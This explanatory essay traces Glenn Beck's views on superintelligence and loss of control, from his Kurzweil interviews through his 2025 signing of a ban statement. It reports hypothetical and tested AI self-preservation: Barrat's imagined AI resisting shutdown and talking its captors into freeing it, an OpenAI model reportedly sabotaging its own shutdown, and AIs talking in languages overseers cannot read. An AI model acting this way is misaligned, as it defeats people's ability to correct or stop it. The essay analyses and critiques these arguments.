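# Glenn Beck on superintelligence, loss of human control and existential risk

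## Who is Glenn Beck, and what did he first say about machines smarter than people?

Glenn Beck is an American conservative broadcaster and author who hosts a radio show and founded the media company TheBlaze. He has written twenty-four bestselling books, with number-one titles in fiction, non-fiction, self-help and children's picture books, according to the publisher's biography on the bookseller Hugendubel's site. When he had a programme on Fox News, he told viewers that almost 3 million people had watched the previous night's broadcast (Fox News, 2010). TheBlaze claims to reach 64 million people across all its shows and outlets (Press and Appearances, *Two interviews on future possibilities*, 2025). Beck has talked about machines smarter than people since at least 2008. Between 2008 and 2013 he was mostly hopeful about them and rejected regulation outright, but in October 2025 he signed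 a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in essentially every field. One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps build a stronger one. If the rounds of improvement came quickly enough, AI's abilities would surge, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. If alignment fails, researchers fear a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

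"Singularity" usually means a predicted point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or direct, but Beck has used the word for several different things. According to TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013), he used it in a single broadcast in January 2013 for both the point where people and technology become indistinguishable and the point where machines surpass people in intelligence. He used it differently again that December, after a *Time* journalist received a sales call about health insurance from what he concluded was a robot, though the voice insisted that it was a real woman. In TheBlaze's *'Hysterical and Terrifying'* (2013), Beck takes the call as a sign of the approaching singularity, a time when "you won't know the difference between reality and virtual reality". His remarks about the singularity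 are therefore not necessarily about superintelligence, since a machine can deceive people in this way without being smarter than they are.

### Kurzweil

Most of Beck's early ideas about machines smarter than people came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who built reading machines for blind people. Kurzweil's central idea is a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use today's tools to build better ones, so each generation of technology takes less time to develop than the last. On Edge, an online science magazine, he gave computer design as an example and described Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth in a series of such trends.

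Kurzweil told WNYC Studios that information technology doubles in power basically every year. Twenty-five doublings would multiply its power by about 33 million, which is why he forecast that what now fits in a pocket will fit inside a blood cell in 25 years. His best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the ten decades count for 20, 40, 80 years and so on up to 10,240, which adds up to a little over 20,000. From curves of this kind, he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045. In TheBlaze's *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012), he estimated that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He expected people to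 merge with it rather than compete with it, and thought they might not have to die.

Beck interviewed Kurzweil on CNN Headline News on May 30, 2008, and told viewers he had been trying to get him as a guest for ten years. They talked about health, fossil fuels, terrorism and joining technology with the body, and Kurzweil showed off a phone that read documents aloud. Kurzweil also said that solar power was doubling every two years and was seven doublings away from being the world's dominant energy supply. At that pace, seven doublings would have taken until 2022, when solar power still met only a small part of the world's demand. Capacity did double at roughly the pace he gave, but seven doublings multiply a quantity by only 128, and in 2008 solar power supplied less than a thousandth of the world's electricity.

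By the second interview, on November 20, 2012, Beck was both more impressed and more suspicious. TheBlaze reported him saying that he and Kurzweil met about every five years, and that more of the predictions seemed to be coming true each time. But he also asked Kurzweil what separated him from "somebody who worked in the eugenics program in the 1930s". *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (Danaylov, 2012) transcribes that question and a few others that Danaylov found funny. Beck said he avoided Google's search engine, although it worked better than Yahoo's, because "I am helping you create artificial intelligence if I use Google". He told Kurzweil that he was both celebrating and despising him, because he did not know how it would end.

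Beck's question about eugenics drew on history he also covered in his book of that year, *Cowards*. An early passage discusses Madison Grant, whose 1916 book *The Passing of the Great Race* won admirers for eugenics among American progressives. Beck compared Kurzweil to the clever people who had set out to improve the species. He objected to what such people might do to others, and did not raise the possibility of machines with aims of their own.

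Beck still believed the forecasts. A year later, Press and Appearances' *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (2013) described him as a strong believer in Kurzweil's work. Weingarten's *Inventor Kurzweil* (2013), an article for TheBlaze, listed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among Beck's favourite books.

### "Adapt or Die"

*Cowards*, published in June 2012, five months before the second interview, is mostly political polemic. Its last chapter, "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion", is about AI and goes well beyond Kurzweil. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, a LessWrong post from that month, included the chapter's text and list of citations. LessWrong is a discussion forum with close ties to the AI-risk researchers the chapter cites.

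The writer, whose identity is in question, begins with a time traveller showing an iPhone to scientists in 1678 to illustrate that people are bad at imagining change. The writer then cites Kurzweil's record, saying that 78 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 8 per cent roughly correct. That scoring is generous, since one prediction counted as correct was that most portable computers would have no keyboard by 2009, which is true only if MP3 players and phones count as portable computers.

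The writer then calls Kurzweil's definition of the singularity rather vague and replaces it with the older, more precise idea of an intelligence explosion, which was unusual for a popular book of the time. In an intelligence explosion, people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. It improves itself without waiting for the next human innovation, and each improved version is better at making further improvements, until the system is smarter than all of humanity put together. By then it is as far ahead of people at science, politics, invention and social skills as a calculator is at arithmetic.

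That is a fair account of recursive self-improvement, except that the writer gives no reason to think each round would yield enough to power the next, which the process requires. The writer offers forecasts instead. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, expected some kind of singularity by 2048, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton expected an intelligence explosion near the middle of the century. The philosopher David Chalmers gave even odds by 2100, and participants at a 2009 conference on AI tended to give even odds by 2045.

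The main text compares humans with chimpanzees to show what a little extra intelligence can do. The two share 95 per cent of their genetic code, by the writer's figure, yet only humans developed farming, vaccines and space travel. An AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might easily cure cancer and find clean energy. A sidebar headed "Intelligent Design?" uses the same comparison to warn that people will be no more able to negotiate with smarter machines than chimpanzees can with people, so a great deal depends on the machines' goals.

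According to the sidebar, every kind of AI that anyone then knew how to build "definitely would not want the same things we do". The problem is technical and doesn't involve malice. An AI is made of mathematics, which determines its goals, and nobody had worked out how to express human preferences mathematically. Doing so would take a more flexible "decision theory" (a formal rule by which a system chooses its actions) and new methods for making sense of what people value. The writer names two groups working on this, the Singularity Institute in America (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and the Future of Humanity Institute in Britain, and complains that humanity spends more each year on lipstick research than on this work.

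The citations support this. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on how AI could raise or lower the risk of global catastrophe, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", and Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value". Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser was running it in 2012. Dewey's technical paper is about how to design an agent that learns what to value instead of maximizing a reward signal, which is very close to the research the sidebar calls for. *Cowards* therefore presented the core of the alignment problem in plain English in 2012, two years before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public.

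The chapter still ends with the hope that, if people prepare, the intelligence explosion could be the best thing that has ever happened, possibly even ending suffering and death. In the sidebar, preparing means solving the problem of machine goals, but by the closing pages it means becoming a well-rounded person who can change jobs many times and keeping officials and entrenched companies from getting in the way. The chapter cites the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that the world economy, which then doubled about every fifteen years, might double in a week to a month. The writer fears that people would waste these gains. For example, a machine might find the cure for cancer and the Food and Drug Administration might refuse to allow it. "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be," the writer argues, adding that those who hope to slow progress by dragging the country "toward serfdom"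 will fail anyway, because the explosion will come as long as science continues.

These two positions conflict. If no known design would give an AI the same goals as people, the machines are a problem whatever the regulators do. The sidebar reads like a summary of the Singularity Institute's papers and the ending like a Glenn Beck monologue, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

### Who wrote it, and who was pleased

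That mismatch might reflect how Beck makes books. *Cowards* had 14 writers and seven other contributors and researchers, according to The New American's *Book Review*. Beck told *USA Today* that the story of his 2010 thriller *The Overton Window* was his, but that a contributor, Jack Henderson, "went in and he put the words down". Dimiero quoted the remark in *Who actually wrote "Glenn Beck's" The Overton Window?*, written for the watchdog group Media Matters. Harriet Parke wrote all of another novel, published under Beck's name in November 2012, according to a *Salon* report relayed by the Southern Poverty Law Center (2012). Media Matters and the Center are both hostile to Beck, but the remark about Henderson is Beck's own.

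Who drafted "Adapt or Die" is still unknown. The New American's reviewer gave the number of writers but didn't say who wrote which chapter, and readers in the long discussion under *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* made many guesses but named no one. Several of them doubted that Beck had read the papers. One thought he had probably heard of Kurzweil and left the Singularity Institute's publications to someone else. Another replied that Beck was very unlikely to let an assistant add such views without his noticing. Both could be right, because Beck could have approved the text and agreed with it without reading the papers himself.

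Accounts of his broadcasts from November 2012 to February 2013 support the same conclusion. They repeatedly mention Kurzweil's themes of exponential growth, the merger of people and machines, and the date in the 2040s, but not the sidebar's warning about what machines would want. It is reasonable to treat the optimism and the attack on regulators as Beck's own. Crediting him with the alignment argument in 2012 requires much more caution because, although he put his name to it, it is unclear whether he had absorbed it.

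The LessWrong readers were startled, and one suspected a hoax. Some were delighted, including one who called the chapter the best mainstream write-up of the Singularity Institute's work so far and thought that greater social acceptability would let clever and rich people get involved. Others thought Beck was about the worst possible messenger, because his reputation was terrible among the donors, academics and policy-makers the institute needed. One reader feared that the subject would become "one of Beck's ideas" and that people would then take sides on it by party. A defender replied that the chapter named Kurzweil more than ten times, so nobody could mistake the idea for Beck's, and that critics had better material to mock in Beck's hours of daily broadcasts and about 20 books. The worried reader came round to the defender's view of the risk. Readers still disagreed about whose opinion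 counted, that of Beck's audience of millions or that of the much smaller class that trains mathematicians and funds research.

The chapter puzzled people on the right. The New American, a magazine with ties to the John Birch Society, was most surprised that the book had technology save everyone after so many pages on the coming totalitarian state.

### Fire and self-government

In January 2013 Beck, who had bought a 3D printer, asked in TheBlaze's *Here's a Recap of Glenn Beck's Awesome New 3D Printer* (2013) whether the world was morally ready for such machines, and predicted that the government would regulate them heavily. A week later, on January 17, he devoted a whole programme to the singularity and argued that regulation could not work. "The answer is not, should not and cannot be regulation," he said. He expected technology to move so fast that any rule would be out of date by the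 time it passed.

Beck's evidence was the work of his guest Cody Wilson, who wanted anyone to be able to print a firearm at home. Wilson had put the design for a high-capacity magazine online while politicians were proposing to ban such magazines. By his count, people downloaded it more than 50,000 times within a week, TheBlaze reported. This is a good example of something a government can hardly stop, because the design is a small file and the printer fits on a desk. Beck generalized from it to technology as a whole, but he gave no argument that a machine smarter than people would be as easy to copy or make.

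Beck wanted self-government in the moral sense. People would have to "tame" themselves, know why they were doing what they did, and be strong in ethics, community and decency. He compared technology to fire, which improves the lives of those who master it and harms those who lose control of it. A fuller quotation from the same broadcast, in Press and Appearances' *Glenn* (2013), includes his statement that "it's nothing to fear as long as we are in control" and, straight afterwards, that nothing is stopping it. His reassurance depends on people staying in control. Good character can help them do so when the danger is a person misusing a tool, but it does much less against a system that designs its own successors without a human designer, which Beck had described that evening as the next step.

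Beck talked about fire again on February 6, in the programme described in TheBlaze's *'Transhumanist Movement' Is Coming* (2013). "If it controls you, you're in trouble," he said, but his examples were again of human choices, such as the Obama administration's memo on drone strikes against American citizens. He and his guest, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, discussed transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to end ageing and raise human abilities far above their present limits. Gelernter accepted machines that repair or strengthen the body, but he objected to merging them with the mind because he said this would change thought itself and people would lose what makes them human. He blamed a scientific culture that had abandoned the Jewish and Christian belief in the sanctity of life and treated science as its own justification.

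Gelernter also responded to Kurzweil's exponential curves. He said that paint has improved over the centuries but painters have not improved exponentially with it, because human nature has stayed the same. This is hard to dispute as a point about people, but it doesn't rebut the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which the painter would also be a machine. Beck turned to religion and law. He asked what is left of the Declaration of Independence's claim that people's creator endowed them with unalienable rights if they lose the idea of the soul and become creators themselves. He still thought the future was bright, as long as people went into it with open eyes.

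## How did he come to warn that AI could end humanity?

A year after his conversation with Gelernter, Beck questioned people who were building the technology. On February 24, 2014, Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, and Jared Cohen, who ran its think tank Google Ideas, spent an hour on his television programme discussing their book *The New Digital Age*. In TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck Has a Fascinating Talk With the Google Guys* (2014), Beck asks whether a conscious robot would be alive. Schmidt answered, "Maybe, maybe not," and said nobody would be able to simulate such a thing for many years. Beck replied, "2030, according to the guy who works for you," citing a forecast by Kurzweil, whom Google now employed as a director of engineering.

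Beck also brought up Kurzweil's suggestion that people might download their consciousness into a computer. Schmidt called this speculation and complained, in *Glenn to Google* (2014), that Beck was "describing things as fact when there is a lot of guesswork". Beck said the world they were projecting was "possibly dangerous" unless everyone first talked about what life is.

Beck was still annoyed on the radio the next morning. "I was shocked at how much Eric was denying in his own book," he said in *Glenn reacts to his interview with Google's top executives*. The charge is only partly fair, since the forecasts Schmidt had played down were mostly Kurzweil's. Beck's co-host, Stu Burguiere, made much the same point when he said the two executives think about the technology differently from Kurzweil.

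Beck had better grounds for doubting another of Schmidt's assurances. He had asked what would stop somebody sinister from taking over Google, which he considered far more powerful than J. Edgar Hoover had been. Schmidt said that the staff would riot and that it was "not going to happen", but a prediction about how employees would react is a weak safeguard. In 2014, then, Beck mainly feared that bad people would take control of a powerful company.

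### Elon Musk

That June, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told CNBC that he had invested in the AI company Vicarious mainly to keep an eye on the field. He saw a "potentially dangerous outcome" and mentioned the *Terminator* films. When the interviewers asked what anyone could do about it, he said he didn't know. One of them remarked that it was ironic for an inventor to worry about inventions. Beck was furious with the interviewers. He said on air that Musk "may not be right, but he's no dummy", and compared them with Schmidt and Cohen, who had dismissed Kurzweil.

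Musk had given hardly any argument that Beck could borrow, except that the people who built the machines in *Terminator* hadn't expected that result either. Beck took from him the idea that a man so close to the technology deserved a hearing. That is a sensible reason to look into a danger, but little evidence of how large it is.

On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He argued that AI needs regulation because competition prevents any company from safely slowing down alone. Each company expects a rival to crush it if it doesn't build AI, and its shareholders ask why it isn't going faster. A regulator could make all of them pause until it was satisfied that they could proceed safely. Musk also argued that governments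 usually regulate only after many bad things have happened, which would be too late for AI.

Beck discussed the speech on two programmes the following Monday. In TheBlaze's *Artificial intelligence is our 'biggest risk' and must be regulated now* (2017), he wondered how soon robots would take low-skilled jobs and then out-think people. He made a more original argument in TheBlaze's *How do we train artificial intelligence when society has no moral foundation?* (2017). He said AI "will not think like us" and would learn in an entirely new way. In his view, people would therefore have to teach it right from wrong, and he doubted that a postmodern society that no longer agreed on the difference could do so.

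Beck had found a real difficulty, since whoever gives a machine values has to choose them. But even a nation that agreed on every moral question would face the technical problem raised in the sidebar in *Cowards*, which is how to get any values into a machine. Musk's case for a regulator contradicted what Beck had told viewers in 2013, but neither of TheBlaze's reports includes a response from Beck.

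### "The Busy Child"

On January 15, 2018, Beck told his radio audience that he was reading two to four books a week, mostly on AI and the future, and that people's apathy about the singularity worried him. "It may mean the end of humans," he said. He promised that three pages of one book would get listeners to buy it, then read from its first chapter. The transcript is in *'Our Final Invention' Warns That Artificial Intelligence Could End Human Life* (2018).

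The book's author, James Barrat, made documentary films for National Geographic and the BBC. According to Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, Barrat interviewed Kurzweil and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke in 2000, and the conversation with Clarke turned him from an optimist about AI into a pessimist. Danaylov thought Barrat's book was the most thorough reply he had read to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Beck, who had got his hopes about AI from Kurzweil, now got his fears from this critic of Kurzweil.

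Barrat begins *Our Final Invention* with an imaginary AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program every few minutes, becoming 3 per cent more intelligent each time. Its makers cut it off from the internet as a precaution. Soon it passes the human level, and two days later it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

Barrat's arithmetic works, but only because he keeps the gain at 3 per cent for every rewrite. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, or one every 12 minutes for two days. If each rewrite brought half the improvement of the one before, the machine would level off about 6 per cent above its starting point. Neither Barrat's opening scene nor the chapter in *Cowards* gives a reason to expect the gains to hold up.

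The next step in his argument doesn't depend on such speed. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, money and intelligence, and a machine can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. A capable system will therefore tend to seek resources, improve itself and resist shutdown, whatever its makers asked it to do. It will also resist changes to its goals, so makers who wait until the machine is powerful to program in "friendliness" may find that it resists this too.

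Barrat then asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. A clever prisoner could offer the mice cheese, riches or immortality. It could also tell them that the cats are surely building their own superintelligence, and promise protection in return for freedom. Beck read this aloud and stopped soon afterwards, at the warning that a machine that doesn't care about people might promise to help them and then kill them.

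In the book's next paragraph, Barrat cautions readers about the story Beck had just read. He writes that it is a mistake to bargain with a superintelligence as if it were a person, because nobody has any experience of one and people fall back on human motives. The rest of the chapter describes how people might die. An escaped AI could use microscopic machines that copy themselves to turn the planet's matter into something more useful to it, and the waste heat would burn up all living things. (Barrat says machines that double in number every minute and a half would pass 68 billion in ten hours, but they would do so in under an hour.) The AI would do this without hatred, much as people plough up the nests of field mice without hating them or asking their permission.

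Barrat concluded that extinction was "not just possible, but likely" unless people began to prepare very carefully. Beck's "may" was milder. He also added views of his own, including that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take "a matter of hours" and that he hoped the first such system would have no internet connection. He told Burguiere not to be afraid of AI but to "be afraid of ASI."

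Burguiere said it all seemed completely hopeless. Beck wanted a worldwide discussion, and suggested that the good guys might share their technology to make sure they got superintelligence first. He admitted this was still dangerous, but he thought nobody could stop the technology from coming. He said that whoever had it first would control it, and that as long as it was friendly, it could shut down everyone else's attempts.

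This is an odd lesson to draw from those pages. Beck had just read out Barrat's doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, and the prisoner uses the same fear that a rival will build one first to talk the mice into opening the door. "As long as it's friendly" assumes that somebody has already solved the problem the chapter is about. Still, whoever wrote the 2012 sidebar in *Cowards*, the broadcast shows that by January 2018 Beck himself knew the argument that a machine could kill people without malice and was urging it on his listeners.

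### Frankenstein and the elites

In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Beck's audience could try for themselves. In February 2023, Beck's guest Jeff Brown predicted in The Glenn Beck Program's *How Long Until We CAN'T Live Without AI?* (2023) that a personal AI assistant would become the next technology people couldn't live without.

Beck was much gloomier on April 19. "We have created Frankenstein," he said in TheBlaze's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (2023), and he warned that it may be too late to turn AI off. In his example, a simple version of the alignment problem, an AI told to protect the planet might misread the command and decide that the best way was to kill all humans.

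His remedy had changed little in ten years. He again rejected regulation, this time because he said it would only give the government more power. In 2013 he had mainly objected that rules couldn't keep up. He told people to stop worshipping technology, rely more on one another and "concentrate on self-control", none of which would change how an AI interprets an order to protect the planet.

He didn't hold to this position consistently. The title of another episode from after ChatGPT's release called for shutting down the AI revolution at once. Its description, which survives in a garbled repost, AIPressRoom's *Apocalypse GPT*, linked to a campaign against "godlike AI". The guest, Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that everyone would lose unless every major company slowed down. That is close to Musk's 2017 argument, and it raises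 the same difficulty for Beck, who had ruled out government action, because if no company dares to slow down alone, someone has to make them all do it.

In *Dark Future*, published in July 2023, Beck and Haskins were more worried about people than about machines. TheBlaze's excerpt from the book, *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Disruption*, has one passage on the more advanced kinds of AI. In it, Beck is glad that nobody has built AGI or superintelligence yet, because he thinks people are unprepared for either. The rest of the excerpt is about "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, and about the office workers, lawyers and doctors it might replace. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the three paragraphs about it, which Beck had asked for "in the style of Glenn Beck". He says they fooled his editors. Not every sentence in his books can therefore be treated as evidence of what he thinks.

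Beck's co-author, Justin Haskins, explained the book's main concern to Roth in *The next phase of the Great Reset may bring a 'Dark Future'*. He said that elites around the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, wanted to control people and property by building their social and environmental goals into AI and other new technologies. That plan requires AI to do what its designers want, whereas Barrat feared that it wouldn't.

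Both fears came up that November, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. The introduction to The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama* describes a letter that staff researchers sent the board shortly before the dismissal, warning that a discovery called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might threaten humanity. On air, Beck mistakenly said that Altman had delivered the letter himself, which made the staff's warning sound like a confession by the chief executive.

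Beck called AGI "very, very dangerous" and thought it was close. But he also repeated a line he said he had first written eight or nine years before: "Don't fear the machine. Fear the people who are coding the machine." As an example, he read out OpenAI's answer to a question about whether to utter a racial slur if that would save a billion white people. The answer was that it depended on a person's ethical framework. Beck imagined a similar system in charge of scarce food and medicine, sending them to the big cities because their populations were more diverse. He called this "maybe not probable, but possible".

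A machine can pick up its makers' prejudices. But Beck had said a few minutes earlier that AI was "like a black box" and that even the scientists didn't know how it worked. If so, its makers have much less control over its behaviour than his slogan suggests, and there is good reason to fear the machine as well. In 2018 he had told listeners to be afraid of superintelligence itself.

### Hinton's 50 per cent

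In May 2024, Beck focused on AI itself again in an article responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Hinton had left Google the year before so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, Fortune reported. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that governments would need to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because AI would take so many jobs. Beck agreed about the jobs but not about the payment, and proposed that technology companies pay people for their data instead.

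Beck then said that Hinton had given a "50-50 chance" of AI taking over humanity within 20 years. Beck asked whether people wanted to accept a 50 per cent chance that AI would make humanity extinct, and then asked, "How about a 10% chance? Or even 1%?" He questioned whether all the convenience of AI could justify that.

Hinton had instead guessed that in five to 20 years there would be "a probability of half that we'll have to confront the problem" of an AI attempting a takeover. Basic Income Today's *'Godfather of AI' says universal basic income is a good idea* and The Namibian's *We'll need universal basic income* both reprint the remark in the same words. Beck first changed the attempted takeover to a successful one, and then to human extinction.

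Each change raises the figure. A takeover ends in extinction only if an AI attempts it, succeeds, and kills everyone as a result. Hinton put the chance of an attempt at 50 per cent. If, for illustration, each of the other two steps also had a 50 per cent chance, the risk of extinction by this route would be 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). It would be 50 per cent only if an attempt were certain to succeed and success were certain to kill everyone.

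Hinton did use the phrase "extinction-level threat" in the interview, so Beck didn't invent the connection. A month later, Hinton also gave 50-50 odds that AI will become smarter than people, in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). keenon's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* puts his later figure for AI wiping people out at about 10 to 20 per cent, and the host adds that this is Hinton's way of admitting that he doesn't know.

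Beck's argument still works after the correction, because he had already lowered the number himself. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people averages out to 80 million deaths, and nobody would accept that for convenience. The argument's weakness is that his question mentions only "convenience" as a benefit. People who want to press ahead expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty, much as the last chapter of *Cowards* had. Someone who believes that might accept a small risk, or might want to wait until the risk is smaller.

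Beck wrote that Hinton's warnings were the reason he had said for so long that "we are building our new Tower of Babel". In Genesis, people build a tower to reach heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language and scattering them. Just after a solar storm lit up the night sky across much of the world, Beck wrote in TheBlaze's *It may be five years before 'true slavery'* (2024) that a massive flare might be "God freeing us from the electronic overseer". He argued that nothing else would shut AI down, because it would hide in every chip. He called such a flare a possible blessing, although he expected it to knock out power grids and communications as well.

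## What has he said about losing control since 2025, and what does he want done?

In 2024 Beck thought that only a solar flare could shut AI down, because it would hide in every chip. A year later, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, he made a better argument about why people might never dare to try. TheBlaze's parent company, Blaze Media, published a write-up, *Glenn Beck warns of AI’s ‘quiet detonation’*, on June 2, 2025, so the programme aired that day or shortly before.

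### The plug nobody dares pull

Beck started from a TED talk by Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive he had accused in 2014 of denying what was in his own book. Schmidt now thought that people were underrating AI and that machines would soon be improving themselves. He said that if AIs began talking to one another in a language people couldn't follow, someone should unplug them at once. Beck called this the first wise thing he had heard from Silicon Valley in quite some time, then asked whether anyone could do it.

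In Beck's account, an AI rewrites its own code and gets stronger each time. Soon the machines communicate in thousands of languages that nobody can read. By then they may also be running defence systems, factories or the stock market from data centres the size of cities. At that point "you can't pull the plug because we won't understand what we're unplugging", in Blaze Media's tidied version of his words.

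This differs from the argument he read out in 2018, in which Barrat's machine resists shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. In Beck's own version, people keep the machine running for fear of what would stop along with it, so it doesn't have to resist. This version is easier to believe, because it assumes nothing about what a machine would want. It doesn't really need self-improvement either, since an AI that never changed its own code would be just as hard to switch off if enough depended on it. But dependence builds up slowly and by choice, so a country could rehearse shutdowns, keep older systems in reserve, or refuse to put a program nobody understands in charge of its defences, none of which Beck suggested.

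He also thought a machine might resist, and cited a test in which an OpenAI model had sabotaged its own shutdown. "I think it's learned from us, gang," he said. He reasoned that people had decided God doesn't exist, and now that they were creators themselves, their creation might do the same to them and "kill its creator". This gives the machine a human motive, rebellion, which Barrat had warned readers not to assume.

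Near the end, Beck told listeners that "AI is a tool" and that they would be okay if it was in the right hands and its programming was open. That is hard to reconcile with a machine nobody can read or unplug. Some of the broadcast's most solemn lines may not be his. He introduced the passage in which AI "cannot love" and "cannot repent" as something Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had written for someone's speech.

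### Ants

xAI released a new version, Grok 4, on July 9, 2025. Beck's response appears in Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), published three days later. He described narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as three stages, and said the step from AGI to superintelligence "could be overnight". Grok 4 was "like an alien life form", and nobody could know how it would view people "when we are ants to its intellect". The alien is a better image than the rebellious child, because it doesn't suggest that the machine's motives would resemble ours.

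His evidence was much weaker. According to the write-up, Beck said Grok 4 scored "100% on any test for any field", but the next paragraph contradicts this by giving its score on a test called ARC-AGI as 16.2 per cent. The perfect score xAI announced at the launch was on one mathematics competition, by a costlier version called Grok 4 Heavy. By xAI's own figures, that version got about 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Solving 16.2 per cent of ARC-AGI's visual puzzles was a good result for the time, but it doesn't measure how far away AGI is.

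Even so, the documents for a House hearing on July 16, four days after the write-up was published, include a printout of it with the claim about perfect scores unchanged.

### Signing a ban

Beck had not yet called for a halt to AI development when he wrote a 2025 article about Stargate, a project by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres and power plants. "You can't stop it," he wrote in the article, which Press and Appearances reprinted. He agreed with President Trump that America, not China, should lead in AGI: "If anyone must master AGI, it better be us." As a remedy, he proposed a "parallel movement" for dignity, decentralization and liberty. In October, in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck issues chilling warning*, he compared the race to dominate AI to the Manhattan Project and called it "a million times more enslaving" than nuclear weapons.

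On October 22, 2025, he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. The statement's signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The organisers define superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time FLI published its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

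This was a large change for Beck, who had rejected regulation in 2013 and again in 2023. Dastin's Reuters report, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, led with Beck and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. It described their support as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right, at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in Trump's administration.

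Beck's signature does not commit him to any particular way of enforcing a ban. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, the policy writer Dean Ball objected on the social network X that the statement does not explain how a ban would work and that a ban would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on the aim can push people to work out the details. Another blogger, thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected that no reasonable version of a ban would slow AI much in the next few years. A short statement can leave enforcement open, but Beck has more to explain because of what he used to say about regulation.

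### Tegmark's case

Beck interviewed the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, within hours of the statement's release. The transcript is in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!* Beck kept asking how anyone could stop it.

Tegmark replied that the companies' lobbyists want people to think it's unstoppable, just as an invading army tells the other side not to bother fighting. He said human cloning could have made people rich, but societies decided against it and it didn't happen. When Beck asked whether somebody in China hadn't done it anyway, Tegmark said yes, and that the Chinese government had jailed the man.

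The example is less reassuring than Tegmark made it sound. The scientist, He Jiankui, edited the genes of human embryos rather than cloning anybody. More importantly, the babies were already alive when the authorities punished him. Jailing the first offender may deter others, but that wouldn't help if the first superintelligence escaped control and killed everyone.

Tegmark's other precedent was drug safety. He told Beck that a drug had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and that public anger then led to safety standards. The drug was thalidomide, and the usual estimate is roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it. The real history supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does, since the regulator demanded proof of safety before the harm.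 When Tegmark said he knew no scientist who wanted to abolish the agency, Beck answered, "Right," although *Cowards* had portrayed it as a villain that might block a machine's cure for cancer.

Blaze Media titled one section of its write-up "Call for government regulations". Beck didn't tell listeners why he had changed his mind about regulation.

### Would China stop?

Beck's main objection was that "China is rushing towards it". In 2018 the same worry had led him to conclude that the good guys should get to superintelligence first.

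Tegmark answered that America and China are in two races. In one, they compete for economic and military power with tools they can control. In the other, which he called a "suicide race", they compete to build a superintelligence that neither could control. He compared this with the Cold War, when the two sides competed hard but didn't fire nuclear weapons at each other. They didn't need to trust each other, because each knew that nuclear war would be suicide and that the other knew it too. Beck restated this by saying that the Chinese leaders are "control freaks" who would lose control of their own country if a superintelligence ran everything.

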